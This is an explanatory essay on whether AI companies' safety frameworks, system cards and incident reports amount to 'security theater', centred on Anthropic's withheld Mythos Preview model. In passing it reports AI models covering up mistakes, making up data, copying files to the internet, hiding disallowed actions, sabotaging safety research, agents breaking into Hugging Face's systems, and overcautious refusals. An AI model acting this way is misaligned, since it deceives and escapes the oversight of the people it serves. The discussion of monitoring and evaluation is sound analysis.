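# Are AI safety disclosures "security theater"? The criticism and the case for honest safety processes

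## What AI companies publish about safety, and what "security theater" means

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish the rules they use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, the results of their tests on it, and, increasingly, accounts of what went wrong. Safety disclosure here means anything a developer publishes about how it tests, guards or makes decisions about its models, including reports of failures. Critics call much of it security theater, the security technologist Bruce Schneier's term for measures that mainly make people feel safer, whether or not they improve actual safety. Defenders answer that nobody can yet prove that a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) is safe, and that a company that publishes its process honestly, including its failures, is doing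 about as much as anyone can reasonably ask.

### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework before a particular model exists and revises it over time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Most of them pair capability thresholds with safeguards. A threshold marks the level of skill at which a model would pose a severe risk, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company promises to have the matching safeguards in place before it releases a model past that level, or in some cases before it trains the model any further. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) sorts Anthropic's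 safeguards into those against misuse of the released model and those against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (whoever copies them has the model). The frameworks differ in what they include. METR found safeguards on release in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing in only seven.

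To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, the company runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators usually give the model a series of questions or staged situations and analyze its responses.

The company publishes the results in a system card, which it releases with the model. The card also describes the safeguards and known problems, and it supports the claim, sometimes only by implication, that the model is fit for release in this form. The company writes the card, but outsiders' findings can appear in it. The Norwegian research laboratory Simula, in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, took one of its more worrying figures from British government tests that Anthropic had included in the card.

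In a risk report, a company estimates the overall danger from its models and sets out the evidence and the doubts, so the report need not follow the release of any one model. A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where the operator writes the argument before starting work and a regulator can reject it. When an AI company writes one for its own release decision, by default no regulator can reject it.

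Companies publish incident reports after a model has misbehaved or a safeguard has failed. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had acted without permission, for example by covering up mistakes, making up data and transferring files onto the open internet. The company also promised to report misalignment, meaning behavior that runs against what people intended, from then on. The article also cites anonymous sources who say OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not public, so the six cases are only those OpenAI chose to disclose.

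In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) argues that these documents, including risk reports, are useful because they give readers specific claims to inspect, but that they do not verify a model's safety by themselves.

AI companies first published safety information voluntarily. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including some on testing and sharing information about risks. A year later, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024) that it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not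 keep its risks below their thresholds, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. By then disclosure was becoming a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act has similar provisions. Meanwhile, the companies have loosened some of their original promises, according to a Future of Life Institute study reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

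### Schneier's bracelet

Critics call these disclosures "security theater", a term with a fairly exact meaning that is more forgiving than its usual tone suggests. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) begins in a maternity ward where friends of Schneier's had just had a baby. Every newborn wore a radio tag on an ankle bracelet, and an alarm went off if a baby passed through the ward doors. The United States had seen about 233 infant abductions over the previous 22 years, with some 4 million births a year, so the risk for any one baby was about 1 in 375,000. The risk of dying in infancy was 1 in 145, roughly 2,600 times higher. Abductions had already fallen steeply, mostly because hospitals had run education programs.

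Schneier says the bracelets reassure mothers, whose babies the staff kept taking away for tests. He distinguishes the reality of security from the feeling of it. The reality is calculated from the probability of each risk and the effectiveness of each countermeasure, while the feeling is a psychological reaction to those risks and countermeasures. A person can have either without the other. He defines security theater as "security primarily designed to make you feel more secure".

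Schneier does not think security theater is always bad. When people feel less safe than they are, a measure that only reassures them can make their sense of risk more accurate. One of his examples is the tamper-resistant packaging that American medicine manufacturers adopted in the 1980s after some notorious poisonings. A syringe can pierce the seal, but random poisoning was very rare and people were badly frightened, so the packaging brought their fear closer to the real risk. Security theater becomes a problem when it makes people feel safer than they are. Schneier thinks this is the usual case, because politicians and corporations use it to reassure people without doing the hard work of protecting them.

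In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) defines the term more strictly than he did in 2007, as measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security". The bracelet fits the 2007 wording but arguably not this one, since an alarm does sound at the door. He also changed his view of the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after September 2001 with no bullets in their guns. In 2007 he thought posting them was probably right, as a way to calm a jittery public. In 2009 he lists them as an example of theater and writes that people do not need theater at all, only leaders who behave as though they are safe. He says leaders keep choosing theater because the measures that work against terrorism, such as intelligence, investigation and emergency response, are largely invisible, while a guard checking identity cards looks like security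 to passers-by.

That explanation applies easily to AI companies, because a published document is almost by definition the visible part of safety work. The concession is much harder to apply. Schneier could say that the bracelets did no harm to anyone's judgment because he had the abduction rate, so he knew that the mothers were more afraid than they needed to be. Nobody has a figure like 1 in 375,000 for the chance that a frontier model helps someone cause a catastrophe. Without one, a company cannot show that the public is too frightened and that its reassurance corrects this, and a critic cannot use arithmetic to show the reverse.

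The 2007 wording also depends on what a measure is "primarily designed" to do. Outsiders are badly placed to judge a company's motives, but they may be able to judge its process.

### Four questions about a published process

A good deal of the quarrel over safety disclosures comes from people answering different questions. For any process that a company publishes, at least four are worth asking separately:

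- Has the company described the process clearly enough that a reader knows what it is?
- Does the company follow it?
- Does it work, in the sense of finding the problem or preventing the harm?
- Can an outsider tell?

Answering yes to one of these questions implies very little about the others. A company can describe a procedure clearly and skip it when a deadline is close, or follow it exactly and find that it catches nothing. It can also have a safeguard that works very well but no way to demonstrate this to outsiders.

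Accountants faced a version of this problem when businesses began handing their data to outside firms. In response, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, built a distinction into its Service Organization Control (SOC) reports. SOC 2 reports cover matters such as security and privacy. *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016) describes two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the firm's description of its system and on whether its controls are suitably designed, as of a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, and describes the tests and their results. A rule that departing employees lose their passwords within a day could pass a Type 1 examination if the written procedure was sensible. For Type 2, the auditor would want to check when employees who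 had actually left lost their access.

By that standard, a safety framework resembles the management's description that an auditor starts from. It falls short of a Type 1 report, which includes an outside opinion on the design of the controls. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists what a Type 2 report must contain, which includes the auditor's own opinion and tests as well as the management's description and its written assertion that the controls worked.

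The comparison is useful but slightly too generous to the accountants, for two reasons. First, SOC 2 reports go only to the firm, its customers and others who know enough about the system to read them. Bourke notes that the public version, SOC 3, leaves out the description of the auditor's tests and results. So even in a mature system of assurance, general readers get the conclusion without the evidence and have to rely on the auditor's reputation. Second, SOC auditors work from settled criteria for what a good control is, while evaluators of AI models, as NPR reports, have no uniform set of rules. A control can also work exactly as specified for a whole year without reducing the danger it was designed to address.

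### One safeguard, four answers

A filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is typically a classifier, a separate program that reads the conversation and judges whether to stop it. Companies' own frameworks give them a reason to build one. In the passages that METR reproduces, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits to not releasing a model past that threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

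Describing the filter is easy. The company can state in the system card that the filter exists, whether it screens the user's question, the model's answer or both, which subjects it covers, and who is exempt (a vaccine laboratory might have good reason to be). A reader can check this description for gaps without access to the model.

Checking whether the company follows its description means looking at its conduct over time. The filter might run in the public chat product but not on some route that business customers use, or an engineer might switch it off during an outage and forget to turn it back on. Settling the question would require a record of where and when the filter was running. A Type 2 auditor would ask to see that record, but a framework, which is written in advance, could not contain it.

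Another question is whether the safeguard works. A close parallel in the public record is a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American stockpile. Because the agency could not share classified material and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they generated hundreds of synthetic test cases from the agency's example prompts, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the filter was 96% accurate in testing.

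That measurement is far better than none, but a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error: dangerous requests that get through and harmless ones that the filter stops. Suppose a biological filter correctly judges 96% of dangerous conversations and 96% of harmless ones, and ten conversations in a million are dangerous. In a million conversations, it will catch nine or ten of the ten dangerous ones, but it will also stop about 40,000 harmless ones, many of them from biology students, and the company will feel some pressure to loosen it. A filter that never stopped anything would score 99.999% for accuracy on the same traffic. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried fifty times would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the company may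 close the account after the third, so the 87% figure is only a reason not to read 96% as "nearly always safe".

In November 2026, Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests can miss harm that emerges over a longer conversation, because people extract information by gradually escalating their requests. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", the company wrote, as quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

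Outsiders can't easily tell how well the filter works. Anyone can type in an alarming question and watch the model decline it, but this shows only that the filter exists and stops that question. To estimate how much gets through, an outsider would need a large set of realistic dangerous requests and someone qualified to judge which answers would have helped. The company has good reasons not to publish the requests or the answers. Claims unrelated to weapons can also be hard to check. Simula found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card, because those results depended on internal test systems, large computing budgets or settings that the company does not offer to the public.

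### Two opposite charges

People who use the phrase "security theater" about AI companies do not all mean the same thing. Some mean that the disclosures hide danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) and accused the companies of communicating "in ways that hide the hard problems". *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the narrower criticism that models often do well on tests of dangerous biological and hacking skills, and that the companies then conclude the models are safe without explaining how the results support this. Simula's criticism is about presentation. The British tests in Anthropic's card found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise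 safety research tasks, and Simula objects that this finding appears under a reassuring headline. Anthropic did publish the finding, so "hide" is a strong word for that case.

Others mean that the disclosures exaggerate danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's nuclear filter both a magic trick and security theater in Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (2025). She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if the model never saw nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to guard. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, treats talk of danger as a sales pitch, because saying that a product might end civilization implies that it is powerful. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in the Associated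 Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. In the same article, Anthropic responds that it has called for regulation for years, and OpenAI responds that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

A company's warning about a danger becomes theater in Schneier's sense when the company also presents a safeguard against it, since fear alone makes nobody feel safer. Schneier calls an overly specific scenario that frightens people more than the data warrant a "movie-plot threat", and he thinks leaders are much too fond of defending against such threats. Khlaaf's complaint about the nuclear filter fits his account well. Whether it also fits a biological filter depends on how much an unfiltered model could help a novice, and much of the relevant biology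 is in the open literature, unlike the design of warheads.

A critic can consistently accuse a company of hiding one danger and exaggerating another, and Khlaaf has made both charges. When Anthropic amended a central promise in its framework, she said that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She also faulted it for dwelling on distant catastrophes and neglecting the ordinary harm that chatbots do now. The charges contradict each other when they concern the same danger. In the case of biological risk, a critic would need to show that the unfiltered model helps novices more than the company admits, if the charge is hiding the risk, or less, if the charge is exaggerating it. Either test requires the unfiltered model, which the company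 has. This imbalance is worst just before a release, when, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out, the companies have been working for weeks with models that nobody else has seen. The public cannot tell whether a warning issued then is salesmanship or an honest early report.

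## The case that safety disclosures are theater

The critics' argument does not require anyone at an AI company to lie. It starts from the position of the company that writes the document and has five premises:

1. The company gains when readers feel reassured.
2. The company chooses what to test and which results to publish.
3. Readers cannot check the results.
4. The document would therefore look much the same whether or not the process works.
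5. The reassurance weakens the pressure for binding rules.

Critics rarely state all five together. Khlaaf covers most of the first three in one complaint about a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. In a press report that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she says the decision serves the company's "safety first" image and makes it harder for experts to validate its claims. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport applies the fourth when he argues that people should, for now, almost entirely discount what AI companies claim about their own models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an advocacy organization, states the fifth in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), where he says the companies' talk of caution dissipates and redirects political will that might have achieved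 something.

### Rules that drift away from the work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organizations adopt the offices, plans and procedures their society considers proper because this brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, the organization keeps it on paper and lets the daily work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A school, for example, may check carefully that its teachers hold the right certificates but hardly ever look at what happens in their classrooms. Close inspection would expose the gap between procedure and practice, so everyone involved prefers to assume good faith.

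Critics who make this argument don't have to settle the question of motive that Schneier's 2007 definition raises, because decoupling can happen without anyone planning it. The people who write a safety framework can believe all of it while engineers at the same company work to a different schedule.

Applied to AI companies, the theory predicts that their frameworks will resemble one another, because each company writes what governments and peers expect. They are similar, but companies worried about the same dangers would also write similar rules. A better test is the theory's prediction that companies will avoid close inspection of whether they follow the rules.

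Michael Power, a professor of accounting, examined how inspectors work in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors can rarely examine the thing people care about, such as the quality of teaching, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it. The organization learns to produce records that an auditor can read, and the public is reassured because an audit took place.

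Power also described nearly the opposite failure, which he called colonization. The organization rearranges its work around whatever the auditors measure. An AI company would be doing this if it tuned its models to the tests in its next system card. Its published process would have changed its conduct a good deal, so "theater" would be the wrong word, but the models might be no safer.

Safetywashing, a term modeled on greenwashing, means presenting work or figures as safety progress when they do not make systems safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues reduced dozens of models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning to a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, so a company can report better safety on those tests after doing nothing except train a larger model. Ren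 and colleagues recommended safety tests whose scores do not rise automatically with capability.

Companies have since published figures that a reader could easily misread in this way, though some include a warning. OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes on one of its internal tests fell from 18.8% with an earlier model to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it launched in September 2026. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, the model it withheld in April, describes it as both the company's best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. These descriptions can both be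 true, because a more capable model can do more damage when it fails, even if it fails less often. A company that published only the reassuring half of either pair of findings would be safetywashing.

### How well the premises hold

It is hard to dispute that companies gain from reassurance, but that alone is weak evidence that their disclosures are theater. The incentive matters when a company also controls the test and nobody else can repeat it. Drug companies also gain from good trial results, but their trials are still informative because the companies have to register in advance what they will measure and show regulators the data.

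AI companies have a great deal of control over how their models are tested, and in some respects that control is growing. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the model scores near the maximum on many of the company's most objective evaluations, so they can no longer measure further progress. The company says its remaining evidence is more uncertain, consisting of noisy trends in past performance and reports from its own staff about what the model does well and badly. These may be the best available methods, but they leave more to the company's judgment than a test with a pass mark does.

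The company also controls the description of what it did. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model, Anthropic corrected a passage about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard). The red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Anthropic deserves credit for making the correction and listing it at the front of the document, but a reader of the first version probably could not have caught the mistake.

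Readers can check some safety claims but not others, so the premise that they cannot check is too strong. The obstacle is sometimes vagueness rather than secrecy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the safety sections for models anyone can download are often too vague to test.

The weakest premise is that the document would look the same whether or not the safety process works. Under Bayes' rule, a reader updates the odds that the process works by multiplying them by a ratio, which is the probability of seeing this document if the process works divided by the probability of seeing it if the process doesn't. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and a company with a sound process would publish a reassuring card 95% of the time, while one with a hollow process would do so 90% of the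 time. The ratio is about 1.06, so the reader goes from 50% to roughly 51%. If the critics are right, a reader can finish a card of more than two hundred pages and learn almost nothing about whether the process works.

The card for Mythos Preview doesn't fit this description very well. Anthropic reports rare cases in which its models took clearly disallowed actions, and rarer ones in which they seemed to hide this deliberately. It also says that late in the evaluation it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the models could do and of trusting its monitoring too much, and that it is not confident it has found all such problems. A company with a hollow process probably would not have found these problems, and one that wanted only to reassure people probably would not have published them. The admissions may well lower readers' confidence in Anthropic's testing,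 but they still inform readers, contrary to the premise that readers learn nothing.

A critic can reply that some damaging results are flattering, since a disclosure like "Our model can break into any browser" also advertises the model. This is a fair point about capabilities, but it doesn't apply to the late oversights, which make the company look careless and don't help it sell anything. The premise still holds for reassuring statements. When Anthropic concludes that the risk from misaligned models is "very low, but higher than for previous models", readers are mostly relying on its judgment, and a less careful company could have written the same words.

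Even if the first four premises were all true, they would show only that a reader cannot tell whether the process works. Schneier's stricter 2009 definition of security theater requires evidence that the process does nothing for actual security.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute over Mythos Preview is a useful test of the charge because outsiders later obtained some of the missing evidence. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. Its Project Glasswing program gave access to about 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

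Anthropic's main reason was the model's skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them. In one experiment with known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had one by morning. The company expects such models to favor defenders in the long run but thinks attackers could benefit first, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete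 attack worried them most.

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its safety framework. The company's published rules therefore did not require one of its most conspicuous acts of restraint.

Opinion divided quickly. Henry Ajder, a deepfake and generative AI specialist, said he did not see the announcement as security theater and that the claims appeared to be "substantial". Khlaaf objected, in the same report from the AI Now Institute, that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. False-positive rates matter because somebody has to check each alarm, so a program that flagged every line of code would find every flaw and still be useless. And if an ordinary scanner finds the same flaws, the new model is less dangerous than it sounds.

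On 13 April, Schneier called the affair "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. He reported that a security company, Aisle, had found the same flaws using older, cheaper, public models. (A commenter's understanding was that Aisle had shown those models exactly where to look, which is a much easier task.) But he also accepted that the new models were more sophisticated attackers and that the people who were panicking were right about the problem. His longer essay, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, is milder. He complains there that the public had seen a "highlight reel", but he says that none of this is an indictment of Anthropic and treats the decision to hold the model back as evidence of seriousness. He wants independent auditing and compulsory publication of overall performance figures.

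For the one figure of this kind that Anthropic had published, contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that claims about thousands of severe flaws rested on these 198 reviews. flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* notes that the system card's 244 pages contain no count of newly discovered flaws.

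Anthropic had a respectable reason for saying so little, since more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published a hash for several of the flaws, which is a short string of characters that a formula computes from a document. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the document or write a different document with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. If the document matches the hash, readers will know that Anthropic already had it in April, but they still won't know how many false alarms came with it.

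Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the missing false-alarm rate on 22 May. The model had rated 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them, found that 90.6% were real, and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. About one in eleven of the checked reports was a false alarm, which is a good rate for this kind of work, though the model had probably filtered out its weaker findings before the count.

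The May figures make the April one look selective. Reviewers upheld the severe rating for about 69% of the real flaws, compared with 89% exact agreement among the first 198 reports. Chance cannot explain the 20-point gap, because a random sample of 198 should come within about seven points of the true figure. Either the early reports differed from the later ones or the reviewers judged them by a different standard. "Highlight reel" was a fair description of the first 198, though nothing suggests that Anthropic chose them to impress anyone.

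In June, Schneier found it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and said that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). By Anthropic's count, 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported had been repaired. The company had explained that the usual 90-day period for repairs was still running, that some repairs happen without an announcement, and that the volunteers who maintain the software were overwhelmed. Schneier's complaint is stronger about overall figures than about individual flaws, which security researchers routinely keep secret until someone fixes them. He also wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, but it is difficult to see how he could know this if Anthropic was withholding the data.

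The best independent evidence concerns carrying out attacks, which is a different skill from finding flaws in code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. These results count against Newport's suggestion that Mythos Preview was perhaps just Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI would not say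 whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

Outsiders have also checked Anthropic's records and found problems. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public ledger in which Anthropic lists the flaws it has disclosed. It showed 202 repaired, 245 withdrawn and 2 duplicates, with most of the rest awaiting an outcome. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings were real. The doubt is reasonable but not conclusive, because withdrawing a mistaken report takes an afternoon while repairing a real flaw can take months, so withdrawals will be overrepresented among the early outcomes. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, while the ledger listed 202. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude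 rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, but he used public records, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

So the claim that the model was a dangerous attacker held up fairly well, but the claims about how many severe flaws it had found held up only partly. The reasons for keeping it from the public are harder to assess, mainly because of what Anthropic did next. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards meant to stop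 ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, while a less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to a small group of defenders. Perhaps the safeguards were nearly ready on 2 June and the statement was already out of date. Otherwise, either the warning was too strong or the release was too early, and the public has no good way to tell which.

Some independent observers still accept the original decision. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a business analysis that treats safety as a commercial asset, also finds the argument for a cautious rollout convincing.

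### Danger as the advertisement

The other version of the theater charge is that the company gains from alarm. Olson makes the simplest form of this argument, that talk of danger is a sales pitch. Newport quotes the commentator Mo Bitar, who says Anthropic's launches are like Apple's, except that "the product is existential dread". Refusing customers a model may also make them want it more. OpenAI soon announced that it also had a model it would not release to the public, and Schneier suspected it wanted some of the attention.

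Warnings about AI can still reassure people about the company that issues them. In the Associated Press article, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says he thinks the calls for caution are meant to please investors before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. He argues that the largest companies build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bet, and use safety as the justification.

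Critics bring the same suspicion to regulation. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls to slow down was "very suspicious". Chinese companies were undercutting American ones with cheap models that anyone can download and run, and a September report from Mozilla put such models about four months behind the leading closed American ones. A rule that slowed every company, or treated downloadable models as especially dangerous, would help the companies that are ahead.

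Von Thun says that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke thinks they worry about both safety and money. Their version of the charge is stronger than the one about dread because it doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. A rule written by a sincere market leader can still shut out its competitors, and anyone can see from the text of the rule whether it does.

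Defenders of the companies have a good reply to the cruder claim that companies stoke fear to sell their products. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to interviews about extreme risk that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, conducted with current and former employees of AI companies. Most of those who speak openly have already left. He says that current employees are discouraged from talking about the subject, mainly by company culture and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. If fear sold the product, he argues, the companies would not silence the employees best placed to spread it, and those employees would not feel they had to resign to speak.

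The silence is odd marketing, although Mowshowitz's account is secondhand and a company may simply want to control its message. A chief executive's essay about risks that his company is managing is good for business, unlike an engineer's remark that nobody is managing them. The silence therefore counts against the idea that companies want as much fear as possible, but they could still want a limited amount and want to be seen as offering the remedy.

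There are also signs that the warnings do the companies some harm. In an August 2026 statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that public opinion of AI is poor and considers this a serious problem. He denies that warnings from AI leaders are the main cause and blames a general distrust of companies and governments. He also mentions that some people have urged Anthropic to run a cheerful marketing campaign instead, which suggests that they don't think the warnings work as advertising.

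The critics' remaining premise is that reassurance weakens the pressure for binding rules. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's center for testing AI models, gives it some support. He told the Associated Press that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that center, and that they are promising to set their own terms for audits and pick the auditors. Stosz now works for an evaluation lab, so he has some stake in who does the auditing. The critics are right if legislators accept such promises in place of law.

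Events so far don't fit well with the premise that voluntary safety disclosures hold off regulation. California made safety frameworks compulsory after two years of voluntary ones. In September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An observer quoted by thezvi had the impression that every senator there knew the details of the break-in and wanted harsher liability for developers and new legislation. A critic can still argue that the rules would have come sooner and been stricter without years of reassuring documents, and evidence of what has happened can't rule that out.

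## The case that honest disclosure is the responsible standard

Defenders of safety disclosure can accept that readers often have to rely on a company's judgment. But they argue that no method can yet prove a frontier model safe, so a company that has built one can either publish an imperfect process or publish nothing. Publishing lets outsiders find faults in the process and hold the company to its word. When critics attack the companies that publish, they reward the ones that stay silent. Defenders conclude that the public should demand honesty about the process.

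### What nobody can prove

People with different views of the AI companies agree that no one can currently prove a model is safe. A Semafor columnist, in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, compares today's models to the airplanes of the 1920s and says there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports on 12 launches before he resigned, says the obstacle to alignment is that "we don't know how", not a lack of money or effort. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

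A clean test result only limits how common a failure can be, so tests can't rule failure out. OpenAI ran one simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Suppose one kind of sabotage never appeared in 54,000 independent trials. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true rate would be below about 1 in 18,000, with 95% confidence. An agent that handled a million tasks a day could still commit that sabotage 55 times daily. Even this limit assumes that the trials resemble real work and that someone would notice the sabotage.

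A test can also measure the wrong thing. In November 2026, Anthropic pointed out that a model refusing every question about suicide may score well on a test of refusals, although a person in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and information on where to find help. The example appears in Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

Nobody has strictly proved an airliner safe either, but aircraft engineers have evidence good enough to satisfy a skeptical outsider, built up over decades of design rules and crash investigations. AI companies have nothing comparable. The premise is hard to deny when limited to this difference in evidence, but it supports the demand that companies stop building such models about as well as it supports the demand that they be honest.

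### Publish, or say nothing

Instead of publishing an imperfect disclosure or staying silent, a company can decide not to release the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests showed more deception than in GPT-6 Astra and a tendency to push ahead without the user's permission, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In November 2026, OpenAI also proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company that takes this position concedes that it must do more than describe its safeguards.

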